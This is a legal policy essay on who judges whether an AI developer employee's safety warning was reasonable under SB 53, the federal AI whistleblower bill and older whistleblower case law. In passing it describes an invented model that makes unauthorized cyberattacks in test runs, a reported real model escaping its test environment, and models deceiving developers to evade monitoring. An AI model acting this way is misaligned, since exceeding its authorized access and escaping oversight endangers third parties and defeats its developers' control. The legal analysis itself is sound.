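# Who judges whether a technical AI safety concern was reasonable

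## What has to be judged, by whom and when

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients. Such a report is called a protected disclosure, and an employee punished for making one can bring a retaliation claim, usually to get the job back or to receive money. Most of these laws concern illegal conduct. For example, an employee who reports forged accounts can point to the rule the employer broke, and whoever hears the case can look it up.

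Employees of AI developers often have no such rule to cite. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of danger, but only from government employees. Private-sector statutes mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations.

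California narrowed the gap in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53, and a bill in the US Congress would narrow it further. Both cover some employees who warn of a danger when nobody has broken a law, provided the employee's belief was reasonable. Judging whether it was reasonable is hard, because the people who build AI models disagree about what a model's odd behavior in testing means. That decision may fall to a Labor Department investigator, an administrative judge, a jury, or a technical agency that reviews the concern long before any lawsuit. They differ in what they know, whom they depend on, and how soon they consider the concern.

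### Danger, belief and response

People arguing about these cases tend to treat three questions as one: whether the danger was real, whether the employee's belief in it was reasonable, and whether anyone has to act on the report.

Whether the danger was real is a question about the AI system. Engineers can collect evidence about it for years, and their answer can change. A retaliation claim does not settle the question. Whether or not a jury awards an engineer back pay, it has not decided whether the model was safe.

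The question about belief is whether a sensible person could have drawn the employee's conclusion from what she knew on the day she made her report. Later discoveries should not count for or against her. Her belief may have been reasonable even if an audit a year later traces the alarming results to a software bug, and she may have been guessing even if a disaster proves her right. A decider who hears the case after the audit or the disaster will find it hard to ignore, which is one reason it matters when each decider acts.

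An employee's report can be fully protected and still change nothing, because the recipient often lacks the power or duty to act on it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes these limits. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but lacks clear powers to make a company change course. The state attorney general receives employees' warnings but has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody broke the law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over the risks being reported.

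Retaliation claims also involve a separate dispute over motive. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Resolving such a dispute doesn't require a view about AI risk.

### An invented case: six runs out of 400

In an invented case, an evaluator employed by a large AI developer in California tests an unreleased model. In 6 of 400 test runs, the model attacks computer systems outside the test environment without authorization. Of the five in-house reviewers who examine the results, two share her alarm and three blame a faulty test environment. She reports what she saw to the state attorney general, and three weeks later the company dismisses her. Nobody has been harmed, and the developer has broken no law.

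The facts are invented but plausible. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues use that incident to raise nearly the same problem. They say it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

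Six attacks in 400 runs is a rate of 1.5%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 0.7% to 3.2%, so sampling chance alone is unlikely to explain the attacks. Even a rate this low is not very reassuring, because a model that attacked in 1.5% of runs would have about a 78% chance of attacking at least once in 100 runs (1 − 0.985^100), and customers run a released model far more often than that.

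But this arithmetic holds only if the six runs were what they looked like. If the three skeptics are right, the rate outside that test environment could be zero, and further statistics on the same 400 runs would not reveal it. The reviewers read the same evidence differently, which makes the case hard for anyone who hopes to decide it by finding that one side missed something.

### The two halves of a reasonable belief

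Lawyers split reasonable belief into a subjective half and an objective half. The subjective half is the factual question of whether the evaluator actually believed that the model was dangerous. Relevant evidence includes her notes, her messages and what she told the reviewers before she had any quarrel with the company. An employee who privately blamed the test environment for the results, but reported them anyway to embarrass a manager, does not meet the subjective requirement, however alarming the logs look.

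The objective half is whether a stated kind of person could have held the same belief on the same facts. Two incompatible beliefs can both be reasonable, so the evaluator only has to show that her reading fell within the range the facts allowed, not that the three skeptics were foolish or even that most specialists would side with her. The hard part is deciding how wide that range is when experts disagree.

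The "stated kind of person" also has to be chosen. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, uses a disinterested observer, an outsider with no stake in the matter. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud, deciders apply a peer standard, in which the imagined person has the employee's own training and experience. The imagined person is the test and is easily confused with the decider, the real person or body who applies it. A jury of laypeople may have to apply a peer standard and work out what a machine-learning engineer would have made of the logs. An official with a doctorate in computer science may have to apply the outsider's test and put some of her own knowledge aside. A legislature that wants technical knowledge to count can write it into the test or appoint a decider who has it, but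 there is no reason to expect the same results from both.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblower provisions, in section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, protect a "covered employee" who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information she passes on reveals a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

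The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
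- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The evaluator in the invented case therefore needs reasonable cause to think that the six runs were genuine attacks, that the model would behave the same way outside the laboratory, and that an attack of this kind could hurt more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. Her colleagues argued only about whether the runs were genuine. A company lawyer would probably dispute whether the harm could reach those figures. The definition helps her because it is about risk. She has to believe that the risk of harm was foreseeable and material, but not that the harm was likely.

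LawAI considers this threshold high and hard to calculate, and worries that it will deter people from reporting. As worded, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times might not qualify either, because they would not arise from a single incident. A cyberattack that a person orders the model to carry out does not qualify at any scale. However, LawAI considers "reasonable cause to believe" a whistleblower-friendly standard, which California's general whistleblower law already used.

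The definition of a covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", is vaguer. LawAI thinks that a broad reading could include anyone with information security duties, and a narrow one only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The evaluator should qualify on most readings. Contractors and outside evaluation firms would not, although developers commonly use contractors for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If she had done her 400 runs as a contractor or for an outside firm, her claim would probably fail before anyone assessed the science.

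The recipient she chose qualifies under the law, which protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

SB 53 offers an easier route, though it is closed to the evaluator on the assumed facts. Any employee, covered or not, can report what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework had promised to halt work on a model after results like these, and the company had carried on, the evaluator could have reported the breach. The decider would then compare the framework with what the company did, and would not have to judge most of the science.

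The company probably had nothing to report. Developers must notify the state of critical safety incidents, but most kinds of incident count only if harm has already happened. LawAI identifies one exception, a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Large developers also submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. Apart from these reports, SB 53 relies on employees to warn of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, so it matters a good deal how deciders interpret "reasonable cause".

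### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect a "covered individual", including current and former employees and independent contractors, for reporting what that person "reasonably believes" to be an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. It has no numerical threshold. A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, which is not what the evaluator is worried about. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

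Sayidali and colleagues call this approach considerably broader than SB 53's and "arguably better suited" to the uncertain risks of frontier AI. They note that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose such a danger, but the clause is narrower. The violation is the failure to respond, so the evaluator would have to believe reasonably both that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had mishandled it. The company would answer that it convened five reviewers, that most of them found a fault in the test environment, and that this was an appropriate response. The drafting therefore makes whether somebody ought to have acted part of what she must have believed, although it is in principle a separate question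 from whether her belief was reasonable.

Read literally, the bill also protects an employee who reports an actual violation on poor grounds, because it covers information about an AI violation *or* about conduct that the person reasonably believes to be one. SB 53 would not protect the same employee, because it considers only her grounds. A federal retaliation claim could therefore succeed because the danger was real, even though that is supposed to be irrelevant to such a claim.

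Her report to the state attorney general does not quite fit the bill's list of recipients, which includes "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and Congress. In a federal statute, "the Attorney General" ordinarily means the U.S. Attorney General, so the evaluator would argue that her state's office is a law enforcement agency. She should win, since the bill does not limit law enforcement agencies to federal ones. She would then complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department gave no final decision within 180 days.

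None of this is law yet. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, submitted an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical". The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists it as amendment 6115, one of more than 200 that senators submitted that day, and shows that it was "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate this means only that the amendment is on file and a senator may call it up later.

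In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. He evidently failed, because Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), dated November 5, describes the bill as still pending. The defense bill, which could carry the whistleblower provisions, was also unfinished on December 1, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still circulating language on chip exports for its final version. The next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and the sponsors would have to start again.

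### Where good faith is enough

Some statutes do not require the belief to be objectively reasonable. Illinois dropped that requirement when it amended its Whistleblower Act, effective January 2025. Section 15 (740 ILCS 174/15) used to require "reasonable cause to believe" that the employer had broken the law. It now requires a "good faith belief" that the employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

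The federal rail safety law (49 U.S.C. 20109) contains both standards. A railroad worker must reasonably believe that the conduct they report violates federal safety rules, but need only act in good faith when reporting a hazardous safety condition.

At least one appeals court has read "good faith" in the rail law as a subjective test. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2021), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a worker who reports a hazard must honestly believe it exists, but that the belief need not be objectively reasonable. That reading is hard to resist because the same section uses "reasonably believes" elsewhere. Illinois courts have had less than two years with their new wording, but an employer who argues that the belief must still be objectively reasonable will have to explain why the legislature removed the old words.

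In principle, then, nobody has to weigh the science. If the evaluator's case came under a law like the one in Illinois, the three skeptical reviewers would matter only as evidence of whether she still believed in the danger after hearing them out. In practice, I expect that whoever decided the case would still weigh some of the science.

A decider who doubts that anyone could have believed a claim will doubt that the employee did, so a belief's plausibility becomes evidence that it was honestly held. The subjective standard also has a drawback, because employers must tolerate reports from people whose alarm is sincere but baseless.

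SB 53 applies a good-faith standard only to the anonymous internal channel that large developers must run. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities present the kind of danger described above. The company must then send her monthly updates and brief its board every quarter. Protection from retaliation under the same section, however, depends on reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee who uses the channel honestly, loses her anonymity and then loses her job has no claim under section 1107.1(a) unless she also meets this stricter standard. The evaluator would therefore gain little on this point by going through the internal channel first, because her claim would still depend on six test runs and on somebody's judgment of what a reasonable person could conclude from them.

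### The deciders

| Decider | When it acts | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agency or AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models), where a law gives it a screening role | Before any retaliation case | Whether the concern deserves action, protection or both |
| Recipient of the report, such as a state attorney general | When the report arrives | Whether to investigate the danger; it does not rule on the retaliation claim |
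| Labor Department investigator | After the employee files a complaint of retaliation | Whether the evidence supports the complaint |
| Administrative law judge (a hearing officer inside an executive agency) | After a party contests the investigator's findings | The facts and the outcome, including whether the belief was reasonable, without a jury |
| Trial judge | Before and during a court trial | Which experts the jury may hear, and whether the evidence is strong enough to go to the jury |
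| Jury | At the end of a trial, possibly years after the report | Whether the employee held the belief, whether it was reasonable, and whether the report led to the punishment |

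## The disinterested-observer test

The disinterested-observer test governs federal employees' claims under the Whistleblower Protection Act. It would apply to an AI developer's staff only if a legislature copied it or a court used it to interpret a newer law. A court might well do so, because SB 53 and the federal bill both echo the Act's phrase "substantial and specific danger" and neither specifies whose view determines whether a concern was reasonable.

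### White and the college standards

The test's wording comes from the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999). The case concerned John White, a civilian education officer who worked with the colleges teaching at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 the Air Force was introducing the Bright Flag Quality Education System, a set of standards for these colleges. According to the Federal Circuit's later ruling in the same dispute, *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the standards covered classroom hours, placement tests, computer systems and library resources, among other things. White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 of the 50 or more institutions in the program.

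On May 4, 1992, at a meeting of Air Force officials and college representatives, White said the Air Force had given the schools too little notice and too little say. He also said some of the standards were so burdensome that airmen would lose opportunities to study. Four weeks later his supervisor, who had lost confidence in his ability to support the program, moved him to an administrative post for 120 days at the same pay.

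White claimed that he had disclosed gross mismanagement, one of the kinds of wrongdoing the Act lists. His claim went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against their employers. An administrative judge there ruled against him, and the Board's members reversed the judge. Their fullest explanation is in a 1998 decision, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *White v. Lachance* brief to the Supreme Court. They held that an employee could show a reasonable belief by proving that he was familiar with the activities in question and that similarly placed colleagues shared his view. White knew the program well, and other education officers agreed with him. Under this approach, the Board did not need to study the standards themselves.

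This made some sense, because board members are not education specialists, and agreement among people who do the job is evidence that a belief is not eccentric. But the federal Office of Personnel Management pointed out that White's colleagues might be unreasonable too, so somebody had to check whether their shared belief had a rational basis.

The Federal Circuit agreed and sent the case back. It held that the Board must review the evidence independently. Colleagues' agreement "may be of some relevance", but an employee's subjective view "is not sufficient even if shared by other employees." The Department of Justice defended the ruling by comparing it to police searches. Before finding probable cause for a search, a court would ask what facts the officers had, even if several of them shared a suspicion. White finally lost in 2004, when the court accepted that the standards were a debatable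 policy.

### What the observer knows, and what "could" means

The court asked whether "a disinterested observer with knowledge of the essential facts" that were "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" could "reasonably conclude" that the government's actions showed gross mismanagement.

Because the observer has no stake in the dispute, the court told the Board to consider personal bias and self-interest in both White and the colleagues who supported him. Employees do not have to be disinterested themselves, and since 2012 they cannot lose the statute's protection because of their motives. An evaluator who loathes her manager may still have good evidence, and the observer judges that evidence without sharing her feelings.

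The observer knows the essential facts the employee knew and any she could easily have found out. So an employee cannot help her case by refusing to look for facts, and an employer cannot undermine it with evidence she had no way of getting. In White's case, both sides relied on reports published after he spoke. In 2004 the Federal Circuit called these irrelevant except where they reflected information he could have had at the time.

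"Could" sets a lower standard than "would". Suppose ten sensible outsiders read the same test logs and three conclude that the model is dangerous. The employee's belief that it is dangerous meets the "could" standard, because some reasonable people reached the same conclusion, but it probably fails the "would" standard, because most did not.

Recent opinions differ on whether the test is what a disinterested observer "could" conclude or what one "would" conclude. The Eleventh Circuit used "could" in *Daniel Lockhart v. Department of Defense* in April 2025. The Federal Circuit used "would" in *Startz v. Army* that October, taking the word from a 2020 decision that relied on one from 2000. Neither 2025 ruling is binding precedent, and the choice of word decided neither case. An employee's lawyer would have a good argument against "would", because the statute has used "could" since 2012. Still,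 an evaluator whose colleagues split three to two against her could lose her case because a judge carelessly used "would".

### What Congress changed in 2012

The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* added the test to section 2302(b) of title 5 of the U.S. Code almost word for word. The court had framed the test around gross mismanagement, but the statute applies it to every kind of wrongdoing it lists, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

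The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012) explained in its report why it wanted the test in the statute. Congress was protecting more kinds of reports, so that, for example, an employee would no longer lose protection because she had complained to the wrongdoer or because somebody else had raised the matter first. The committee recognized the worry that ordinary workplace disputes would become whistleblower cases, and it relied on the objective test to filter out frivolous ones. Congress also excluded disagreements over lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that her disclosure shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, so the test also helps decide which policy disagreements are protected.

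Congress also addressed a passage in *Lachance*. The Federal Circuit had written that any review would start from a presumption that public officials act properly, which stands unless there is "irrefragable proof to the contrary." Irrefragable means impossible to refute. Read literally, the passage required an employee to have indisputable proof of misconduct to show that she had reasonable grounds for suspecting it.

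The Department of Justice denied that the court had imposed any such requirement, and by 2004 both the Board and the court had disowned it. The Senate committee wanted to ensure that no court would revive it. Under the 2012 Act, an employee can rebut the presumption with "substantial evidence", which can be less than a preponderance, so the employee doesn't have to show that misconduct was more likely than not.

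### The test at work

In August 2004 Matthew Drake, an investigator for the US Agency for International Development in Budapest, emailed a senior official to report that American officials had been drunk on duty at an embassy party, and attached photographs. Within a month his supervisor wrote a memorandum transferring him to Washington. The administrative judge accepted that the officials had behaved as drunk people might, but thought a sober "enthusiastic partygoer" could have behaved the same way. The judge ruled against Drake because he had not proved that alcohol was the cause.

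In *Drake v. Agency for International Development* (2008), the Federal Circuit reversed this decision because the judge had required Drake to prove an actual violation. The judge should have asked whether an observer with Drake's information could reasonably conclude that there had been one. Drake may have had a grudge, because the agency had charged him only that May with being intoxicated on duty. The court described the charge but did not hold it against him.

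The administrative judge reasoned much like the three skeptical reviewers in the invented case, who blamed the test environment. After *Drake*, an employer that wants to defeat a claim with an innocent explanation must show that the explanation was so clearly better that no reasonable observer could have rejected it. However, *Drake* concerned whether guests at a party were drunk, and people can form a view about that without technical expertise.

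The Federal Circuit's *Edenfield v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022) involved an objection that looks more technical. Mark Edenfield was chief of anesthesia at a veterans' hospital in Tennessee, where physicians had been obtaining patients' informed consent on the day of an endoscopy. The hospital planned to let nurse practitioners and physician assistants obtain it the day before. Edenfield objected that this broke the department's handbook, which required the person obtaining consent to be trained and authorized "to perform the procedure or to provide the treatment". The nurses and assistants could not perform endoscopies. The hospital replied that they provided related treatment, such as preparing patients and following up afterwards.

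The Board thought the handbook plainly supported the hospital. The court found it ambiguous and both readings reasonable, and declined to choose between them because a belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. It noted that at least two other employees had read the passage as Edenfield did, and that one of the department's own witnesses had called the definition "open to interpretation". So his colleagues' agreement did help him, as support for a reading the court had examined for itself.

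The court also refused to count the hospital's approval process against Edenfield. Four bodies had approved the new policy, one of them a board of 20 physicians and the hospital's director. He learned of this only after he had objected, and he could not easily have found out earlier. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer keeps its teams apart and another team had run reassuring tests that the evaluator never saw and could not readily have obtained, those tests would not make her belief unreasonable.

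But *Edenfield* is weak evidence that judges can handle a scientific dispute. The doctors disagreed about what a definition meant, and judges routinely interpret definitions. The court did not have to decide whether the new practice put patients at risk.

The employees lost both of the 2025 cases. Daniel Lockhart, a Defense Department auditor on probation as a supervisor, returned to his old post after a poor evaluation. Of the ten disclosures he identified, seven criticized how his supervisor had managed audits and three disputed his performance evaluations. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Board's finding that these were disagreements over policy and performance. Its review was deferential, so it asked only whether the Board's findings were rational and supported by evidence.

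Sherman Startz inspected construction for the Army in Alaska. He alleged that agency officials had told him to sign for building materials that never arrived, but the declarations he submitted showed only that contractors had asked him to. He also offered material he had acquired after his report, which he believed confirmed government misconduct. The Federal Circuit called this irrelevant to what he had known when he made the report. Startz therefore could not use later evidence in his own favor, under the same rule that had protected Edenfield from the hospital's later explanations.

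### What the test does well

The best argument for an outsider is that people who work together tend to believe the same things, and not always because of the evidence. White's supporters included colleges that would have to pay to meet the standards. In an AI company, people who join a safety team were often worried about AI before they arrived, so their agreement that something is dangerous is weaker evidence than it seems. A product team's agreement that it is safe is no better, particularly if its members hold stock. In the invented case, a decider who applies *Lachance* properly has to ask what the two had seen, what the three had seen, and whether the logs supported the evaluator's conclusion, because the number of reviewers on each side can't settle the case.

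The outcome also depends on the employee's evidence, whatever her motives. She can still win after a bad performance review if her evidence is good, but she loses if she has only a feeling, even if her motives are entirely good.

The test also leaves room for error, which matters most where nobody has yet been hurt. If the law protected only employees who turned out to be right, an evaluator would have to wait until she was nearly certain, and she might not be certain that a model was dangerous until it caused harm. Under *Drake* and *Edenfield*, she can speak while a sensible person could still doubt her. In this respect, the test favors employees much more than its history in White's case suggests.

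### Whether the observer understands the facts

The obvious objection is that an outsider who has all the facts may not understand them. An ordinary, intelligent person who reads the logs of the six runs will see thousands of lines of commands and error messages and be unable to conclude anything from them, even though he has the same information the evaluator had.

The statute specifies what the observer knows, but not what he is able to understand. The cases don't clearly fill this gap, though several phrases in them seem to. In *Edenfield* the Federal Circuit imagined an observer "standing in Dr. Edenfield's shoes", but it was discussing what information he could have obtained, and it did not say whether he had medical training. In *Drake* the Federal Circuit quoted an earlier Board decision about "a reasonable person in his position". A position might include the training needed to hold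 it, but the court had no reason to decide whether it did, because recognizing drunkenness takes no training.

Experience has counted against an employee at least once. *Lachance* quotes a 1992 decision, *Haley v. Department of the Treasury*, in which the court called an employee's claim untenable partly because, as an experienced examiner, he should have known better. If a decider may use an employee's expertise to find her belief unreasonable, fairness suggests that he should also use it to see why her belief made sense, though the court has not said this.

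The Act's supporters have always meant it to cover technical warnings. The Senate committee quoted a 1978 report that listed "the nuclear engineer who questions the safety of certain nuclear plants" among the people who deserved protection. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Initial Decision* (2022) repeats a similar example from the case law, in which a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate makes a protected disclosure, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment does not. The example is about how specific a warning has to be. It assumes that somebody can tell whether the engineer had good grounds for her claim, but doesn't explain how a layperson would do so.

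Many reported dangers do not raise the problem. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Opinion and Order* in Dom Wadhwa's case concerned a medical professional who had complained of specific security failures at a hospital and linked them to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened staff. The Board held that the prospect of bodily injury to staff was serious enough to count as a substantial danger. It is much easier to see how poor hospital security could lead to an injured doctor than how six odd test runs could lead to a cyberattack that costs $1 billion.

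Some people who work with these laws describe the test as if the observer were an expert. Tom Devine, who argued in *Lachance* for the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, said in evidence given in Canada that a belief is generally reasonable if peers "who have similar knowledge and experience could agree with you" (openparliament.ca, 2023). His description fits a peer standard, but the US statute doesn't say this.

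The test is probably most workable if the evaluator's expertise is treated as part of the facts the observer knows. An evaluator can explain much of what she knows in terms an outsider can use. For example, she can explain that this kind of fault normally produces random errors, but that the model instead tried one password after another and stopped once it was in. If she knew these things when she reported, they are among the essential facts that the observer also knows. The Board did roughly this in White's case when it relied on witnesses who said that education experts could reasonably disagree about the standards.

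This approach fails where experts can't explain their judgment. An engineer who has read thousands of logs may rightly feel that one looks wrong but be unable to say why. The disinterested observer would miss the problem, though a colleague with the same experience might see it at once.

The words "readily ascertainable by the employee" make the test harder for a skilled employee to meet, because what she could easily have found out depends on her skill and access. A receptionist who came across the logs could not have checked the test environment for faults, but an evaluator perhaps could have done it in an afternoon. The evaluator's training therefore adds to the facts the observer is supposed to know, but nothing in the test guarantees that he will interpret those facts as she would.

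### Borrowing the test for AI developers

A court that borrowed the test would have to alter it. Under the statute, the observer judges what "the actions of the Government" show, and the Federal Circuit noted in *Startz* that the Act does not extend to purely private misconduct. Even a federal scientist who tests commercial models might fall outside the Act if she reported only that a company's model was dangerous, without connecting the danger to anything the government had done or neglected. Under SB 53, the observer would instead have to judge whether the information showed the kind of danger that law covers. The court should also drop the presumption that officials do their duty, because a private developer is not a public official.

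With those changes, the evaluator in the invented case would have a good claim but not a certain one. The observer would have the logs of all 400 runs and the arguments of all five reviewers, because she knew of them before she went to the attorney general. Neither the two colleagues who shared her alarm nor the three who blamed the test environment would settle the claim on their own. The test-environment explanation would hurt her most if she could easily have tested it, for instance by repeating the six runs in a repaired environment, but didn't. If the repeat would have taken weeks or needed permission she lacked, its result would not count. She would also have to point to evidence in the logs of a foreseeable and material risk of an attack on real systems, with harm on the scale that SB 53 requires. If she could explain this to an outsider, he *could* reasonably share her conclusion,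 even if he leaned towards the skeptics. If her only evidence was her trained sense that the model was doing it on purpose, she would probably lose.

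## The test of a peer with the same expertise

An evaluator who cannot explain her alarm to an outsider has a better chance of having her concern found reasonable under the peer standard, because it is judged from the perspective of someone with her training and experience. Labor Department adjudicators apply this standard under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and other laws that protect private-sector employees. Sarbanes-Oxley requires only that the employee "reasonably believes" the employer broke one of the listed laws. The Senate report on the act mentions a "normal reasonable person standard", and the reference to training and experience comes from case law.

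### The altered charts

The Administrative Review Board gave the main statement of the test in *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011). The Board hears appeals from the Labor Department's administrative law judges. Parexel tested drugs for manufacturers. According to the complaints, Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse in its Baltimore unit, noticed in March 2006 that four charts did not show when the subjects had taken certain cognitive tests. When she pointed this out, a colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer complained to the study's coordinator, who called it "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, who managed the unit's case report forms, also complained, and in May she reported that the times recorded for blood samples were false. Parexel had dismissed both women by mid-August.

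An administrative law judge dismissed their claims without a hearing. He considered it irrelevant what the women believed about the link between false trial data and the frauds that Sarbanes-Oxley covers. The Board reversed him and held that each woman must actually have believed that Parexel was breaking one of the listed laws. It held that the objective half of the test depends on what a reasonable person would know in the same circumstances and "with the same training and experience". The belief may be mistaken, and an employee may report a violation before it happens if the facts she knows give her reason to think it is likely.

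Neuschafer and Sylvester had expertise in only part of what they alleged. A research nurse knows how a false time affects a clinical trial, but has no special knowledge of how corrupted trial data might become a fraud on shareholders. The Board thought their accusations might be reasonable for people with their background, and sent the case back for more fact-finding. It cited an earlier case against the same company, in which a court excused an employee of limited education for relying on what her employer had told her. That court added that a legal expert might face a higher standard.

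The test also applies outside financial fraud. In a ruling summarized in the U.S. Department of Labor's case reporter, the Board took similar wording from a Secretary of Labor decision about employees who refuse unsafe work. The federal AI bill uses the phrase "reasonably believes" and sends complaints to the same department, so if it passes, the department will probably apply the peer standard to AI developers' staff too.

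### The accountant who should have checked

The Fifth Circuit's *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008) is the best-known example of expertise counting against an employee. Laura Waldon, a certified public accountant, was an administrator at Stewart Enterprises, a chain of funeral homes and cemeteries. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had issued a bulletin that barred public companies from counting revenue before they delivered the goods. Waldon told her superiors that some internal accounts did not follow the bulletin. But the bulletin applied only to accounts filed with the SEC, and Waldon testified that she knew the internal ones did not have to comply.

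The court held that because Waldon was a licensed accountant, her belief had to be judged "from the perspective of an accounting expert." An expert could have checked the company's public filings for the same fault, and Waldon had not done so. The court expressly left open whether the same complaint from a layperson would have been protected.

So the court did use her expertise against her, though this probably did not change the result. Her testimony would have hurt her under any test, and a disinterested observer would also have known about public filings that she could easily look up. The court was also deferring to a judge who had heard six days of evidence. Two colleagues who brought the case with her, Patricia Allen and Dana Breaux, lost too, and the court said nothing about their training. All three had complained about billing errors but knew the company was trying to fix them, which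 made it hard to believe that the company meant to deceive its shareholders.

The court only expected an accountant to know accounting, so the Employment Law Group, a law firm, went too far when it complained that the court seemed to expect whistleblowers to become experts in securities law. But employees with financial expertise can fail this test even when their job is to look for problems. Proskauer's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment on SOX Whistleblower Claim* describes a 2019 ruling against a vice president whose employer, an oil company, had assigned him to investigate its financial performance. He concluded that it was booking taxes as revenue in some internal reports. The Fifth Circuit held that he had no objectively reasonable belief that the company was misreporting its revenue to the SEC, and he lost without a trial.

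Waldon and the vice president had both found something odd in internal documents, but the law concerned what went to the SEC. An AI evaluator has to make a similar connection, because she sees how a model behaves in a test environment, while SB 53 concerns what it might do outside that environment.

### What a surgeon may believe

British law protects a worker who discloses information that, in the worker's "reasonable belief", tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal used a hypothetical case to explain how specialist knowledge affects whether a belief is reasonable. A healthy young man goes into hospital with a sports injury and dies on the operating table. A layperson might reasonably conclude that somebody was negligent, while an experienced surgeon, who knows the risks of the operation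 and more about what happened, might reasonably conclude that nobody was.

The tribunal wrote that "it works both ways": the surgeon's training entitles his opinion to respect, but he has to look at all the material, including the patient's records, before he makes an accusation. The tribunal added that whistleblowers who work inside an organization also deserve respect for what they know of it.

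The real claimant, Ihab Korashi, was an obstetrician and gynecologist in Wales. In May 2006 he told the police that a senior colleague's gross negligence had caused four deaths. An outside professor who examined the cases found no connection between the deaths and the colleague's competence, and the colleague had not operated on three of the four patients. The professor thought Korashi had made the allegation without knowing what was in the hospital records. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld findings that his belief was unreasonable and that he had acted in bad faith. The finding of bad faith was enough to defeat his claim over the police report, so the case is imperfect evidence of how much an expert must check.

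Korashi had good grounds for doubting his colleague's competence. A team from the doctors' professional college had reviewed the colleague and recommended two years of retraining. But that did not make it reasonable to blame the colleague for particular deaths. An evaluator could make the same mistake if she had good reason to distrust her company's safety testing and treated that as evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

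Korashi's seniority counted against him in another way. He complained to the medical regulator without first contacting the retired consultant who was investigating his earlier allegations. The original tribunal thought that a hospital cleaner or a nurse might understandably have been too timid to contact the consultant, but that Korashi had no such excuse.

### The case for judging specialists by specialists

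Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend a version of the peer standard that would protect a disclosure if a reasonable person "with a similar level of expertise in equivalent circumstances" would believe the same. They make this recommendation in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide they wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

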